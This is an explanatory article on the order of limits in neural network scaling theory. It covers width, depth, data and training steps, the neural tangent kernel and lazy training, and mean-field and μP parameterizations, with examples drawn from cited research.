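# Order of limits in scaling neural networks: capacity, data and training steps

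## What does it mean for a trained network to depend on the order of limits?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. Mathematical theories of training often replace a real network with an idealized one that is infinitely large, has infinite data, or trains forever, because the equations are simpler. When a theory sends two of these quantities to infinity, the result can depend on which goes first, in which case the limits do not commute. For example, widening a network without bound and then training it for longer and longer can give a different result from training it to the end and then widening it.

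### The quantities that grow

Most networks consist of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of parameters, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. The length of the list is the width, n, and the number of layers is the depth, L. A matrix that turns n numbers into n numbers has n² entries, so the parameter count N is roughly n²L. Width, depth and parameter count all measure capacity, the range of functions the network can represent. The numbers that pass between layers are the network's hidden features, or hidden representations.

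The data consist of D examples (for a language model, D tokens, which are words or pieces of words). A loss function turns the mismatch between outputs and examples into a single number, the loss, and lower is better. Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss by gradient descent. At each step the computer works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, then moves all of them a short way downhill:

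new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient of the loss

T is the number of training steps. In practice, each step uses only a small batch of B examples, where B is the batch size. A run that never repeats an example has D = B × T, so its data and its steps grow together. If a run reuses the same examples, T can grow while D stays fixed.

A claim about the order of limits is always relative to a parameterization, the rule for how initial weights, layer multipliers and learning rates change as the network grows. Without that rule, "let the width go to infinity" has no definite meaning. The choice of rule also matters for depth. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to a running signal. If the rule multiplies each correction by 1/L, where L is the number of layers, the signal in a very deep network changes smoothly from layer to layer, but if it uses 1/√L, the signal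 follows a random path.

### Why theorists use infinite limits

Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many to follow one by one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares this situation to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which still describes a real container of gas. Many theorists hope that networks work the same way, and that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a computer simulation on a grid approximates a continuous fluid. The paper calls this belief the Discretization Hypothesis and adds that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

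However, a fluid simulation has a known target. If different orders of limits lead to different infinite networks, the hypothesis is incomplete until someone specifies which one the finite network approximates.

### Iterated and joint limits

A toy function shows how the disagreement arises. Let

f(T, n) = T / (T + n)

stand for how far training has carried some property of a network, on a scale from 0 to 1, after T steps at width n. No real network follows this formula exactly.

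When T is fixed and n grows, the denominator grows while the numerator stays the same, so f tends to 0. This holds for every T, so the width-first limit is 0 even after T grows. When n is fixed and T grows, the n in the denominator becomes negligible and f tends to 1. This holds at every width, so the steps-first limit is 1. Both are iterated limits, in which one quantity goes to infinity before the other grows. In a joint limit, the two grow together along a stated path. Along T = cn, the function equals cn/(cn + n) = c/(1 + c) at every size, which is 1/2 for c = 1 and 0.9 for c = 9. Habil's *Double Sequences and Double Series* analyzes the same function in different notation and concludes that it has no double limit, meaning a single value that f approaches whenever both quantities are large.

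A real training run has a finite T and a finite n, and both are usually large. With a thousand steps and a width of a million, f is about 0.001. With a million steps and a width of a thousand, it is about 0.999. The ratio T/n determines which limit describes the network, so it is not enough to know that the network is "very wide" or the training "very long".

Limits commute when the result is the same whichever quantity is taken to its limit first. This is a fairly weak property. For Tn/(T² + n²), another of Habil's examples, both iterated limits are 0, but the function equals 1/2 whenever T = n. Theorists who study networks therefore tend to require a stronger property, that the result is the same along every path on which both quantities grow.

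### When the order cannot matter

The order of limits does not matter if a quantity converges uniformly to its infinite-width value as the network widens, and that value itself converges as T grows. Uniform convergence means that, for any tolerance, all sufficiently wide networks are within that tolerance of the infinite-width value at every training time. The quantity then approaches the same limit along every joint path on which n and T both go to infinity. The toy function does not converge uniformly. For any fixed T, a large enough n brings f near 0, but the n required grows with T, and at any fixed width f rises towards 1 as training continues.

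The other condition is monotonicity. If a quantity never rises when either T or n increases, and never drops below some floor, then both iterated limits and the joint limit equal the lowest value it approaches. This is because, for any tolerance, some pair of T and n brings the quantity within that tolerance of the lowest value, and increasing T or n from there can't move it further away. The theorem doesn't apply to the toy function either, since that function rises with T and falls with n.

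Loss usually has a floor, but whether it falls monotonically as resources grow depends on the training recipe. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) found that wider networks reached lower loss when each example appeared only once in training, but that overfitting could break this pattern when the networks passed repeatedly over a smaller dataset. A developer who is free to leave surplus capacity or steps unused can always make the best achievable loss monotone, but a fixed recipe that uses all its resources carries no such guarantee. The theorem also applies only to the loss, and two networks with the same limiting loss can compute different functions.

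### Depth against width

For depth and width, the order of limits matters in some cases and not in others. In the June 2026 talk *Feature Learning in the Proportional Depth-Width Limit*, Li tracks Φ, the mean squared size of the numbers in each layer, through an untrained network of width n with no nonlinearities or residual connections. Each layer multiplies Φ by an independent random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/n. The average of Φ² after L layers is therefore (1 + 2/n)^L times its starting value.

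If the width goes to infinity first, this multiplier is 1 and the randomness disappears. If the depth goes to infinity at a fixed width, the multiplier becomes infinite. Signals then fade to nothing for typical draws of the initial weights and explode for a few rare ones. If depth L and width n grow together with L = cn, the multiplier tends to e^(2c), so a network of this kind has a different limit for each ratio of depth to width.

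In linear recurrent networks, which apply the same random matrix at every position of a sequence, what matters is the number of applications t relative to the square root of the width n, rather than a plain ratio of the two. Reusing the matrix reinforces the directions it amplifies, so errors accumulate faster than in a stack of independent layers. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (Seleznova, 2026) derives an exact formula for the average signal energy after t applications. If t is much smaller than √n, the energy stays at its infinite-width value of 1. If t = c√n, it tends to 2 sinh(c²/2)/c² as n grows. For a width of 10,000, this gives an energy of about 1.04 after 100 applications, 1.8 after 200 and 10 after 300. A plain network of the same width would need a depth in the thousands before finite width mattered much. The theorem covers untrained linear networks, but in the paper's experiments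 with two common nonlinear functions, the energy grew even faster.

The order of the width and depth limits does not matter in some residual networks. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) showed that the two limits commute for one statistic of untrained residual networks, but did not settle whether they commute during training. In *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, Zhang and Hayou (2026) extended the result to trained networks without nonlinearities, using the 1/√L multiplier and a cap on the size of each update. For any fixed number of steps, the root-mean-square distance between the network's output and its limit is at most a constant times (1/√n + 1/√L), where the constant does not depend on the width n or the depth L. Their proof relies on the uniformity condition, which they establish with a bound on the finite-depth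 error that holds at all widths simultaneously.

Without the cap, whether the width and depth limits commute depends on what "converge" means. They commute for the typical network, since after a single step the probability that the output lies far from its limit still shrinks to zero as width and depth grow along any path. They do not commute for the average squared output, which diverges with depth at every fixed width because a few extreme initializations dominate it.

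### Three sources of error

Capacity, data and steps are not interchangeable, because each of them repairs a different fault. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the gap between a trained model's expected loss on new data and the lowest possible loss into three parts:

- Approximation error is the gap between the best possible predictor and the best one that the model family contains. Only more capacity reduces it.
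- Estimation error comes from fitting a finite sample: the function that fits D examples best is usually not the one that would do best on new data. More data reduce it.
- Optimization error remains when training stops before reaching the best fit to those examples. More steps reduce it.

Sending one quantity to infinity removes one error and leaves the others. For example, *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) studies models that solve regression problems from examples in their input. When training time, width and the number of input examples all go to infinity, a loss proportional to L^(−β) remains, where L is the depth and β depends on the task, and only increasing the depth can reduce it.

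Increasing capacity can also increase error. In Bottou and Bousquet's account, a larger family has a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error, since it has more ways to fit chance patterns in a sample. For families that are linear in their parameters, they bound the estimation error by a constant times √(N/D). This bound goes to zero if D goes to infinity first, but becomes infinite, and so uninformative, if N does. If both grow along N = cD, the bound stays constant at a level that again depends on their ratio. This is only an upper bound for a simple family, and neural networks often generalize much better than classical bounds of this sort guarantee, but it shows that the order of capacity and data can matter through the estimation error.

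The available data and computing time also determine the order of limits. If examples are scarce and computing time is plentiful, a developer can train until the optimization error is negligible, which is equivalent to sending T to infinity at fixed D. If time is scarce, Bottou and Bousquet show that a developer can get a better model by optimizing less accurately and using the time saved to process more examples.

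### Loss, function and features

A theory may predict the loss, the learned function (the output for each input) or the hidden features, and these can converge differently. Agreement on the loss is the least demanding, because the loss is an average in which many differences can cancel out.

Vyas and colleagues trained image and language networks of many widths under a parameterization that lets hidden features keep changing however wide the network is. On an easy image task, a width of 128 was enough to reproduce the loss curve of much wider networks for a full pass through five million images. ImageNet, a harder image dataset, required a width of about 512, and a language dataset required about 4,000. Early in training, wide networks also agreed on individual predictions and had similar hidden features. Later, on the harder tasks, narrower networks performed worse, and the width needed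 to match the infinite-width behaviour rose with training time. The toy function shows the same pattern, which is a reason not to assume uniformity in T. Averaging the predictions of several narrow networks removed the random differences between them but did not close the gap to a single wide one.

Different quantities in a network can also converge in different senses and at different speeds. In *ResNets of All Shapes and Sizes*, Chaintron, Chizat and Maass (2026) proved a joint limit for residual networks in which depth and two kinds of width all grow. The outputs approach fixed values. Each coordinate of the hidden features behaves like an independent draw from a limiting distribution, so the theory predicts the distribution of features but not the value of any particular one. With the best choice of shape, the error in the hidden features shrinks as N^(−1/6), where N is the number of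 parameters, and they conjecture N^(−1/5) for the outputs. Halving the error would take 64 times as many parameters for the features and, if the conjecture holds, 32 times as many for the outputs.

Chaintron and colleagues' theorem, like Zhang and Hayou's, holds for a fixed number of training steps. Its error bounds grow faster than exponentially with the number of steps and the number of training examples. They believe that better bounds are possible, but the current theorem does not establish what happens when training time or data grow along with the network.

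### All the quantities at once

Developers do let everything grow. Li puts the cost of a training run at roughly

compute ∝ width² × depth × batch size × steps

The first two factors together are approximately the parameter count, and the last two are the number of examples processed. A larger budget therefore increases capacity, data and steps together, and the matching theory would take a joint limit in all of them. Li remarks that this is technically so hard that most existing work lets only width and depth grow and keeps data and training finite.

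Simon and colleagues sort known results on such joint limits into two groups. For some pairs of quantities, the limits commute under a sensible parameterization, as they do for width and depth in suitable residual networks. For many other pairs, the result depends on a ratio that stays finite, such as data to width, data to parameters, or width to depth in networks without residual connections. They think a limit of this second kind is probably needed to explain compute-optimal scaling, the practice of choosing N and D together to get the lowest loss from a given compute budget.

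Their reason is that a network with infinitely many parameters and a fixed dataset can fit every example perfectly, so the limit gives no information about how performance varies with model size. Blake Bordelon, one of the paper's co-authors, makes the same point about his own work in a talk abstract in ProbAI Hub's *Programme* for the June 2026 workshop where Li spoke. The exact limits assume far more parameters than training data, so they do not cover the regime in which models of different sizes reach different losses.

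## What does a network become when width grows first and the data stay fixed?

If the width of a network goes to infinity while its data and training time stay fixed, the network can become a linear model on random features that don't change during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved this for fully connected networks of any fixed depth, under a parameterization that divides each layer's sums by the square root of the width. Theorists call this the kernel regime, or lazy training. A network in this regime still fits its training examples, even though its individual parameters barely change.

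### How small changes add up

A network with one hidden layer of n neurons is enough to see how this happens. Neuron i turns the input x into a number called its activation:

a_i(x) = φ(u_i · x)

Here u_i is the neuron's list of input weights and φ is the nonlinear function. The network's output is

f(x) = (1/√n) × Σ v_i a_i(x)

where v_i is the neuron's output weight and the sum runs over all n neurons. The weights start as independent random draws of typical size 1. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the sum has a size of about √n, and the factor 1/√n keeps the output near 1 however wide the network is.

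The same factor shrinks the gradients. Suppose the network takes one training step, with learning rate η, on an example with input z and correct output y. Let e = f(z) − y be its error. With squared loss, the weights change by

Δv_i = −η e a_i(z) / √n

Δu_i = −η e v_i φ′(u_i · z) z / √n

where φ′ is the slope of φ. Every weight moves by about 1/√n, and so does every activation, as Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, show for this kind of network. With 10,000 neurons, an activation of size 1 moves by about 0.01, or 1%. With a million neurons, it moves by about 0.1%.

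The output changes by

Δf(x) = (1/√n) × Σ [ v_i Δa_i(x) + a_i(x) Δv_i + Δv_i Δa_i(x) ]

These terms have very different sizes:

- **v_i Δa_i(x).** The change in a neuron's activation is itself proportional to v_i, so this term contains v_i², which is never negative. Neurons with positive and negative output weights move in opposite directions, and both push the output the same way. With 10,000 neurons, each contributes about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and together they contribute about 1. If their signs were random, the total would be only about 0.01.
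- **a_i(x) Δv_i.** This term contains the product a_i(x) a_i(z), which usually doesn't average to zero across neurons. It also adds up to about 1.
- **Δv_i Δa_i(x).** This term multiplies two small changes. Each neuron contributes about 0.000001, so the total is at most about 0.01, and it vanishes as the width grows.

As width grows, the change in the output therefore does not shrink, but the interaction between the two layers' changes disappears. The output then depends linearly on the changes in the weights, so training amounts to fitting a linear model.

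Deeper networks behave in the same way. *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) describes a version in which each entry of a hidden weight matrix moves by about 1/n and each hidden number by about 1/√n. These results depend on the factor of 1/√n in front of the output. Other parameterizations, such as the maximal update parameterization (μP), let hidden features keep moving at infinite width.

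### The neural tangent kernel

Substituting the weight changes into Δf(x) and dropping the term that vanishes gives a simple rule for one training step:

new f(x) = old f(x) − η × K(x, z) × e

K(x, z) = (1/n) × Σ [ a_i(x) a_i(z) + v_i² φ′(u_i · x) φ′(u_i · z) (x · z) ]

K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For any network with a single output, the definition is

K(x, z) = sum over all parameters of (gradient of f at x) × (gradient of f at z)

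A kernel is a function that takes two inputs, x and z, and returns a measure of their similarity. Here, similarity means how strongly a training step on z changes the network's output at x.

As the width grows, K approaches a value that does not depend on the random draw of initial weights, because it is an average over n independent neurons. K also keeps that value during training, because each neuron's weights barely change. It therefore depends only on the architecture and the distribution of initial weights, not on the data.

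*Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) states the theorem for training times up to a fixed bound as the widths go to infinity, so the width limit comes before any limit in training time. Training can be made arbitrarily long afterwards, but by then the kernel no longer changes. The theorem doesn't cover a network of fixed width that trains for longer and longer.

### What the trained model predicts

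With squared loss and an unlimited number of small steps, an infinitely wide network whose output starts at zero ends up as

f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y

Here X is the set of D training inputs, and y lists their correct outputs. K(X, X) is a D-by-D table of the similarities between training inputs, and K(x, X) lists the similarities between a new input x and each training input. The product K(X, X)⁻¹ y gives the training examples coefficients that make the model reproduce all D outputs exactly. The model's output for x is the sum of these coefficients, each weighted by the similarity between x and that training input.

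For instance, suppose two training examples have outputs 1 and 0, and each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The coefficients are then 1.33 and −0.67. A new input with similarity 0.8 to the first example and 0.6 to the second gets the prediction 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.6 × 0.67 ≈ 0.67.

The formula works only if the table has an inverse. According to *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025), it does for networks with at least one hidden layer of ReLU neurons (which replace negative numbers with zero) if no two training inputs point in the same direction. If the network's output does not start at zero, the model fits only the errors left by its starting function and adds that function to the prediction.

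Even in the kernel regime, the amount of data affects how long training should run. The training errors split into patterns, each of which shrinks exponentially at a rate set by one eigenvalue of K(X, X). St-Arnaud and colleagues point out that at a fixed depth the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero as data accumulate. The slowest pattern then takes longer to fit, and predictions after unlimited training become unstable. They propose stopping early, at a time much shorter than the inverse of the smallest eigenvalue.

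Depth causes another problem if it grows after width. In ReLU networks, if K is rescaled so that every input has similarity 1 to itself, the similarity between any two different inputs of unit length approaches 1/4 as depth grows. Putting these values into the formula gives the same prediction for every new input:

f(x) = (sum of the training outputs) / (D + 3)

The model has memorized its D examples and returns almost their average everywhere else. Here too, the useful limit is a joint one. St-Arnaud and colleagues show that predictions can still differ between inputs if training stops early and depth grows slowly enough as the training inputs become more crowded.

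### Why more data do not bring feature learning back

After the width has gone to infinity, adding examples enlarges the table of similarities K(X, X) but does not change K itself. The random initial weights still determine how the model measures similarity.

This does not mean that the model can never learn a complicated function. For inputs with a fixed number of dimensions d, kernel models of this kind can approximate essentially any continuous function if they have enough neurons and data. The problem is how much data they need. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) studies infinitely wide networks in the kernel regime, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. If the number of examples lies between about d^k and d^(k+1), the model can fit at most a polynomial of degree k. With d = 100, this means:

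| Number of examples | Most complicated polynomial the kernel can fit |
|---|---|
| 100 to 10,000 | Linear |
| 10,000 to 1 million | Quadratic |
| 1 million to 100 million | Cubic |

The reason is that K depends only on the angle between two inputs in this setting, so rotating all the inputs together does not change it. The model therefore starts with no bias toward any direction and has to estimate every possible combination of input variables. With 100 variables, there are 5,050 quadratic combinations and 171,700 cubic ones.

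Many of these combinations may be irrelevant. Suppose the correct output is the cube of a single weighted sum of the inputs, (w · x)³. This is a cubic polynomial in 100 variables, but it varies in only one direction, w. A network that can rotate its neurons' input weights u_i towards w needs to find the 100 numbers in w and then fit a function of one variable, which can take far fewer examples than estimating all the cubic combinations. In the kernel regime, the input weights stay where they started, so the model can't simplify the problem this way.

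Yang and Hu cite Chizat and Bach's proof that a feature-learning limit of two-layer networks, unlike the NTK limit, can find this kind of low-dimensional structure. The resulting bound on error for new data does not grow with d. In practice, however, the benefit depends on the target, because gradient descent finds the direction only if its early gradients have some component along it.

The polynomial barrier also depends on inputs being spread evenly in all directions. Photographs and text have much more structure, so a developer cannot use the table to estimate how many images or documents a kernel would need. To find out, researchers have compared kernels and networks directly.

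### Early tests on words and characters

Yang and Hu chose tasks that rely on hidden features. They proved that in the NTK limit, training on one task gives no advantage over random initialization when a developer attaches a new output layer for another task, even if the developer then trains the whole network. In this limit, the first round of training does not change the similarity between two inputs' hidden features, averaged over neurons.

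Their first experiment used Word2Vec, an early method for learning a list of numbers for each word by predicting words from their neighbours. The test consists of analogies, such as finding the word that relates to "queen" as "man" relates to "woman". They trained on two collections of Wikipedia text and compared the NTK limit with networks under μP:

| Model | Smaller text collection | Larger text collection |
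|---|---|---|
| Infinite width, NTK | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Width 256, μP | 41.58% | 54.24% |
| Width 1,024, μP | 42.56% | 55.69% |
| Infinite width, μP | 43.31% | 56.45% |

The zeros follow from the theory. The input gives each word its own slot, so in a network with one hidden layer the initial features of different words are independent random numbers. If these features never change, the model's answer is a random choice from a vocabulary of more than 70,000 words. The test measures the hidden features directly, but a model can learn a useful function without learning useful features, so the test doesn't show that the NTK model would fail at the original task of predicting words from their neighbours.

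The second experiment tested the function as well. Omniglot contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. The model is given one example of each of five characters and must then recognize new drawings of them, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. Yang and Hu first trained each model to adapt quickly to tasks of this kind. The infinitely wide μP network reached 66.42%, and a version with eight neurons reached 64.54%, against 47.82% for the NTK of a ReLU network. The μP network had no nonlinear activation function, so on this task changing the features mattered more than having nonlinear ones.

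Yang and Hu used such simple networks because the feature-learning limit takes a lot of computation for deeper, nonlinear ones. In a follow-up, *Efficient Computation of Deep Nonlinear Infinite-Width Neural Networks that Learn Features* (2022), Yang, Santacroce and Hu acknowledged that researchers had closed the NTK's performance gap only for linear networks with one hidden layer. They proposed a different limit that is easier to compute for deep networks.

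### How quickly error falls with data

A single accuracy score can mislead, since a kernel may win on a small dataset and lose on a large one. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, instead measured how quickly test error falls as data increase. They trained an image network to tell dogs from horses and fitted its error to the formula

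test error ∝ D^(−β)

A larger β means the error falls faster as examples are added. The network is compared with its infinite-width NTK and with its empirical NTK, the kernel computed from the finite network's gradients at initialization. The last column of the table below converts each exponent into the extra data needed to halve the error.

| Model | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
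| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Empirical NTK at initialization | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

The network used the NTK parameterization, so all three models would be identical at infinite width. Its advantage came from its finite width. The exact width made fairly little difference, with an exponent of 0.276 for a network a quarter as wide and 0.279 for one 16 times as wide.

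When Vyas and colleagues fixed the training set at 4,000 images and kept widening the network, its test error first fell and then rose towards the NTK's. The rise was stronger on a digit-recognition task with 1,000 images, where they could train much wider networks. Atanasov and colleagues show a similar effect on CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. As they widened the same network from a width of 64, its test loss rose under NTK scaling but fell under μP.

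These results are consistent with the theorem's order of limits. Vyas and colleagues note that a network matches its NTK when the width is much larger than the number of training examples. In nearly all practical training, the width is much smaller than the number of examples, although the network still has enough parameters to fit them.

Vyas and colleagues also followed the empirical NTK during training. For about the first 140 steps, or about half a pass through the data, the network behaved much like its initial kernel. The network then diverged from that kernel, and its current kernel kept improving until the network had nearly fitted its training set. The improvement was steady on a log-log plot of error against time, whereas earlier work had suggested that the kernel changes quickly at first and then settles.

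Even a kernel taken from a network that has learned some features can improve more slowly with data than a network that continues to learn them. Researchers trained networks on 16,000 or 64,000 images, extracted the resulting kernels, and measured how those fixed kernels improved with more data. The scaling exponents were only about 0.10, although the kernel from 64,000 images performed better than the one from 16,000.

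St-Arnaud and colleagues cite a large 2020 empirical study in which NTKs often outperformed finite networks, though conventional image networks usually did better than the kernels. The scaling experiments covered only a few image tasks, and Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the same gap appears on every dataset.

### Is the optimizer to blame?

In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) argues that the lack of feature learning is not the main reason for the NTK's weak results. An infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature a neuron could learn. Feature learning moves more neurons to useful settings, but increasing the output weights of the neurons already there has the same effect on the output. Sernau proves that changing the output weights can always replace changing the distribution of hidden neurons, provided the initial neurons cover every possible setting.

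He instead proposes that the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates, is the explanation. The standard NTK describes plain gradient descent, but language model developers commonly use Adam, which averages recent gradients and adapts the step size. He derived a kernel for a modified version of Adam and tested it in a six-layer language model by replacing one type of layer with several alternatives. The standard NTK did worse than an ordinary layer whose first weight matrix stayed frozen at its random values. Neither could learn new features in that layer, so feature learning cannot explain the difference between them. The Adam-style kernel closely matched the frozen layer.

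This is good evidence that the optimizer accounts for part of the NTK's weakness. It doesn't show that feature learning is unnecessary, which would require comparing the kernel with a layer whose weights are all trained. Sernau expects the two to converge at infinite width but leaves the experiment to future work.

The 2022 experiments by Vyas and colleagues address the question more directly because they used the same optimizer and settings to train the network and both kernels. The gap in exponents remained, and it also remained when Vyas and colleagues removed momentum, the averaging of recent gradients (0.310 against 0.213), and when they used the whole training set at every step (0.294 against 0.213). They did not test Adam, but a difference in optimizers cannot explain the gap they found.

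Sernau's theorem also concerns which functions an infinite layer can express. The polynomial barrier applies even if the layer can express all of them, because it concerns how many examples the model needs to find the right one. With the Adam-style rule, the prediction is still a weighted sum of fixed similarities to the training examples, so changing the optimizer does not obviously reduce that number.

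Finite networks have a further difficulty because useful random neurons can be extremely rare. In 100 dimensions, only about one random direction in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of a given direction. A network that learns features can turn its neurons towards that direction, but one with frozen features would need an enormous number of neurons to have a few that close to it by chance.

### Does the hidden layer move after all?

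In a November 2025 paper, St-Arnaud and colleagues make a different objection. They argue that features do change in the kernel regime if one looks at the whole hidden layer instead of at single neurons. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on part of the text that Yang and Hu had used. At a width of 10,000, the last hidden layer moved a total distance of 4.9 from its starting point, while the largest change in any one neuron was about 0.1. At a width of 30,000, the total distance was 10.6.

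The standard theory predicts a total distance that doesn't vanish. If each of n neurons moves by about 1/√n, the squared changes add up to about 1. However, the theory also predicts that the total levels off and the change per neuron falls as the network widens. In these experiments, the root-mean-square change per neuron rose from about 0.049 to 0.061 when the width tripled, whereas the theory predicts a fall to about 0.028. The networks were probably not yet close to the kernel limit, so their movement is weak evidence about features in that limit.

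The paper also offers a proof that the similarity between two inputs' hidden features changes during training even at infinite width. It measures similarity by multiplying the two inputs' activations at each neuron and adding up the products. Yang and Hu use the same sum divided by n, which does not change. Both statements can be true because the sum grows in proportion to n, while its change during training stays at about 1. With 10,000 neurons, the sum changes by roughly one part in 10,000.

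Which definition is more useful depends on which output layer uses the features. The change in the features affects the output through the network's existing output weights because the neurons moved in directions that match those weights, which is how the network fits its data. A new output layer starts without that alignment, and Yang and Hu's result on transfer implies that the earlier training gives it no advantage in the limit. The definition that divides by n is therefore the relevant one for judging whether a network has learned representations that it can reuse on other tasks.

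St-Arnaud and colleagues are right that the zero score on word analogies came from an unusually simple network. With a single hidden layer, different words start with unrelated features, but adding a second hidden layer with ReLU neurons makes those features correlated. By the paper's formula, though, that initial correlation is 1/π, or about 0.32, for every pair of different words. "King" starts out as similar to "queen" as to any other word, so the initial features still contain no information about meaning.

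The paper also analyzes networks whose last hidden layer has a finite width while the other hidden layers become infinitely wide. The features in that last layer can change meaningfully, but this limit differs from the one in which every hidden layer becomes infinitely wide.

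## Does infinite width by itself prevent feature learning?

Infinite width does not by itself prevent feature learning; the outcome depends on the network's parameterization. Dividing the output by √n and keeping the learning rate fixed as the width n grows produces the kernel regime. Mean-field scaling instead divides the output by n and multiplies the learning rate by n, so the hidden features keep changing during training at any width.

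### The same calculation with a different multiplier

With mean-field scaling, the output of a network with one hidden layer is

f(x) = (1/n) × Σ v_i a_i(x)

and the learning rate is ηn. The weights again start as independent random draws of typical size 1. One training step on an example with input z and error e changes them by

Δv_i = −(ηn) × e a_i(z) / n = −η e a_i(z)

Δu_i = −(ηn) × e v_i φ′(u_i · z) z / n = −η e v_i φ′(u_i · z) z

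The two factors of n cancel, so an activation of size 1 moves by about the same amount in a network of 10,000 neurons as in one of a million. If η is 0.1 and the error is 1, the activation moves by about 0.1.

The output changes by

Δf(x) = (1/n) × Σ [ v_i Δa_i(x) + a_i(x) Δv_i + Δv_i Δa_i(x) ]

Each term in the brackets is now about 1 in size for a typical neuron. The last term, the interaction between the two layers' changes, vanished in the kernel regime but can now affect the output at any width. The output is no longer linear in the weight changes, so a fixed kernel can't describe training.

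An infinitely wide network with no nonlinearity illustrates the difference. Suppose η is 0.25 and the only training example has input 1 and output 1. The network's output starts at 0 because the positive and negative terms average out. The kernel K(1, 1) is the average of u_i² + v_i², which starts at 2, so the first step raises the output to 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 0.5. If the kernel stayed at 2, the second step would raise the output to 0.75. But the first step also enlarged the weights, which increased K to 2.125, so the second step raises the output to 0.773. The larger kernel accounts for two thirds of the difference, and the interaction between the two layers' updates accounts for the rest.

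The learning rate has to be scaled to suit the output multiplier. If a network of width n divides its output by n but keeps a fixed learning rate, each weight moves by only about 1/n, and the change in the function shrinks to zero as the width grows. If it divides by √n but multiplies the learning rate by n, a single step changes the output by about n.

### Either features or a kernel

Yang and Hu classified all the parameterizations of fully connected networks in which the layer multipliers, initial weights and learning rate scale as powers of n. They kept those that meet two requirements:

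- **Stability.** The hidden numbers start at a size of about 1, and neither they nor the outputs grow without bound as the width increases.
- **Nontriviality.** Training still changes the network's function at infinite width.

They proved that every parameterization that meets both requirements either learns features at infinite width or follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel, but never both. Training changes the last hidden layer's activations by about n^(−r), where the exponent r is calculated from the chosen powers of n. The network learns features if r is 0, and the limit is a kernel model if r is positive, however small. The NTK parameterization has r = 1/2, and mean-field scaling has r = 0.

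A finite network can learn features even when its infinite-width limit is a kernel model, which has fixed features. Suppose a network with one hidden layer divides its output by n^(3/4) and multiplies its learning rate by √n, which gives r = 1/4. Its activations move by about 10% with 10,000 neurons and still move by about 3% with a million.

The theorem covers plain gradient descent for a number of steps that doesn't grow with the width, and it assumes a tanh or smoothed ReLU activation function. Yang and Hu expect the result to hold for most other nonlinear activation functions, but it can fail for linear networks. For example, training only the input weights of a linear network with one hidden layer changes its features, but the output is linear in those weights and therefore follows a fixed kernel. In the theorem, feature learning means any change in the features that doesn't vanish as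 the width grows, whether or not the change is useful.

In the kernel limit, a network's current outputs, the kernel and the next training example determine its next outputs. In a feature-learning limit, the next outputs also depend on the hidden features, so two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to further training. Yang and Hu describe two networks that both output zero for every input. One is untrained, and in the other, extreme earlier updates have pushed every ReLU neuron into the range where it always outputs zero. A training step changes the first network but has no effect on the second.

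### The rules of μP

μP extends mean-field scaling to deeper networks. The table below compares it with the standard parameterization, the default in the software library PyTorch, which uses one learning rate for every layer. The entries show how each quantity scales with width under plain gradient descent, after combining the multipliers in Yang and Hu's definitions with the weights and learning rates.

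| Layer | Initial weights, standard | Learning rate, standard | Initial weights, μP | Learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1/n | 1 | n |
| Hidden | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/√n | 1 |
| Output | 1/√n | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n |

The standard learning rate in the table is the largest one that keeps the outputs bounded. A training step changes each output weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies. The output then changes by the learning rate times a sum of n squared activations, or about n times the learning rate. To keep this change near 1, the learning rate must be about 1/n. At that rate, the hidden layers' activations move by only about 1/√n, so the standard parameterization also has a kernel limit.

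μP removes the conflict by giving the layers different learning rates and starting with smaller output weights. Each layer's update then changes the numbers in the next layer by an amount that doesn't shrink with width. Yang and Hu proved that μP is the only stable parameterization in their family for which every layer updates as much as possible and the initial output weights also contribute fully. They also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, using squared loss. The largest usable learning rate fell as 1/n under the standard parameterization but stayed constant under μP, a property that lets developers tune learning rates on small models.

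### How closely finite networks match the limit

Practical networks may not be close to a feature-learning limit even when one exists. In experiments by Vyas and colleagues, moderately wide μP networks had nearly identical loss curves on an easy image task, but on ImageNet and language data the gaps between widths grew as training continued.

Vyas and colleagues checked whether networks of different widths learned the same features. In an image network, the values of the hidden units followed a bell curve before training. Training shifted the curve and changed its shape, but the new shape was almost the same at every width. In language models, the attention matrices, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, also converged as the width increased. These networks therefore learned features, and the features were similar across widths. Vyas and colleagues did not find this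 consistency under the NTK parameterization, even though it also has an infinite-width limit.

Networks of the same width n differ randomly, with a variance that falls as 1/n. At small widths, the gap that remained after averaging many networks was much larger than these random differences, and it grew for harder tasks.

Reusing data made the agreement less complete. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on 200,000 images, the loss on new images converged across the widths they could test, but the training loss did not. A network can thus be close to its infinite-width limit on new data but not on the examples it has memorized.

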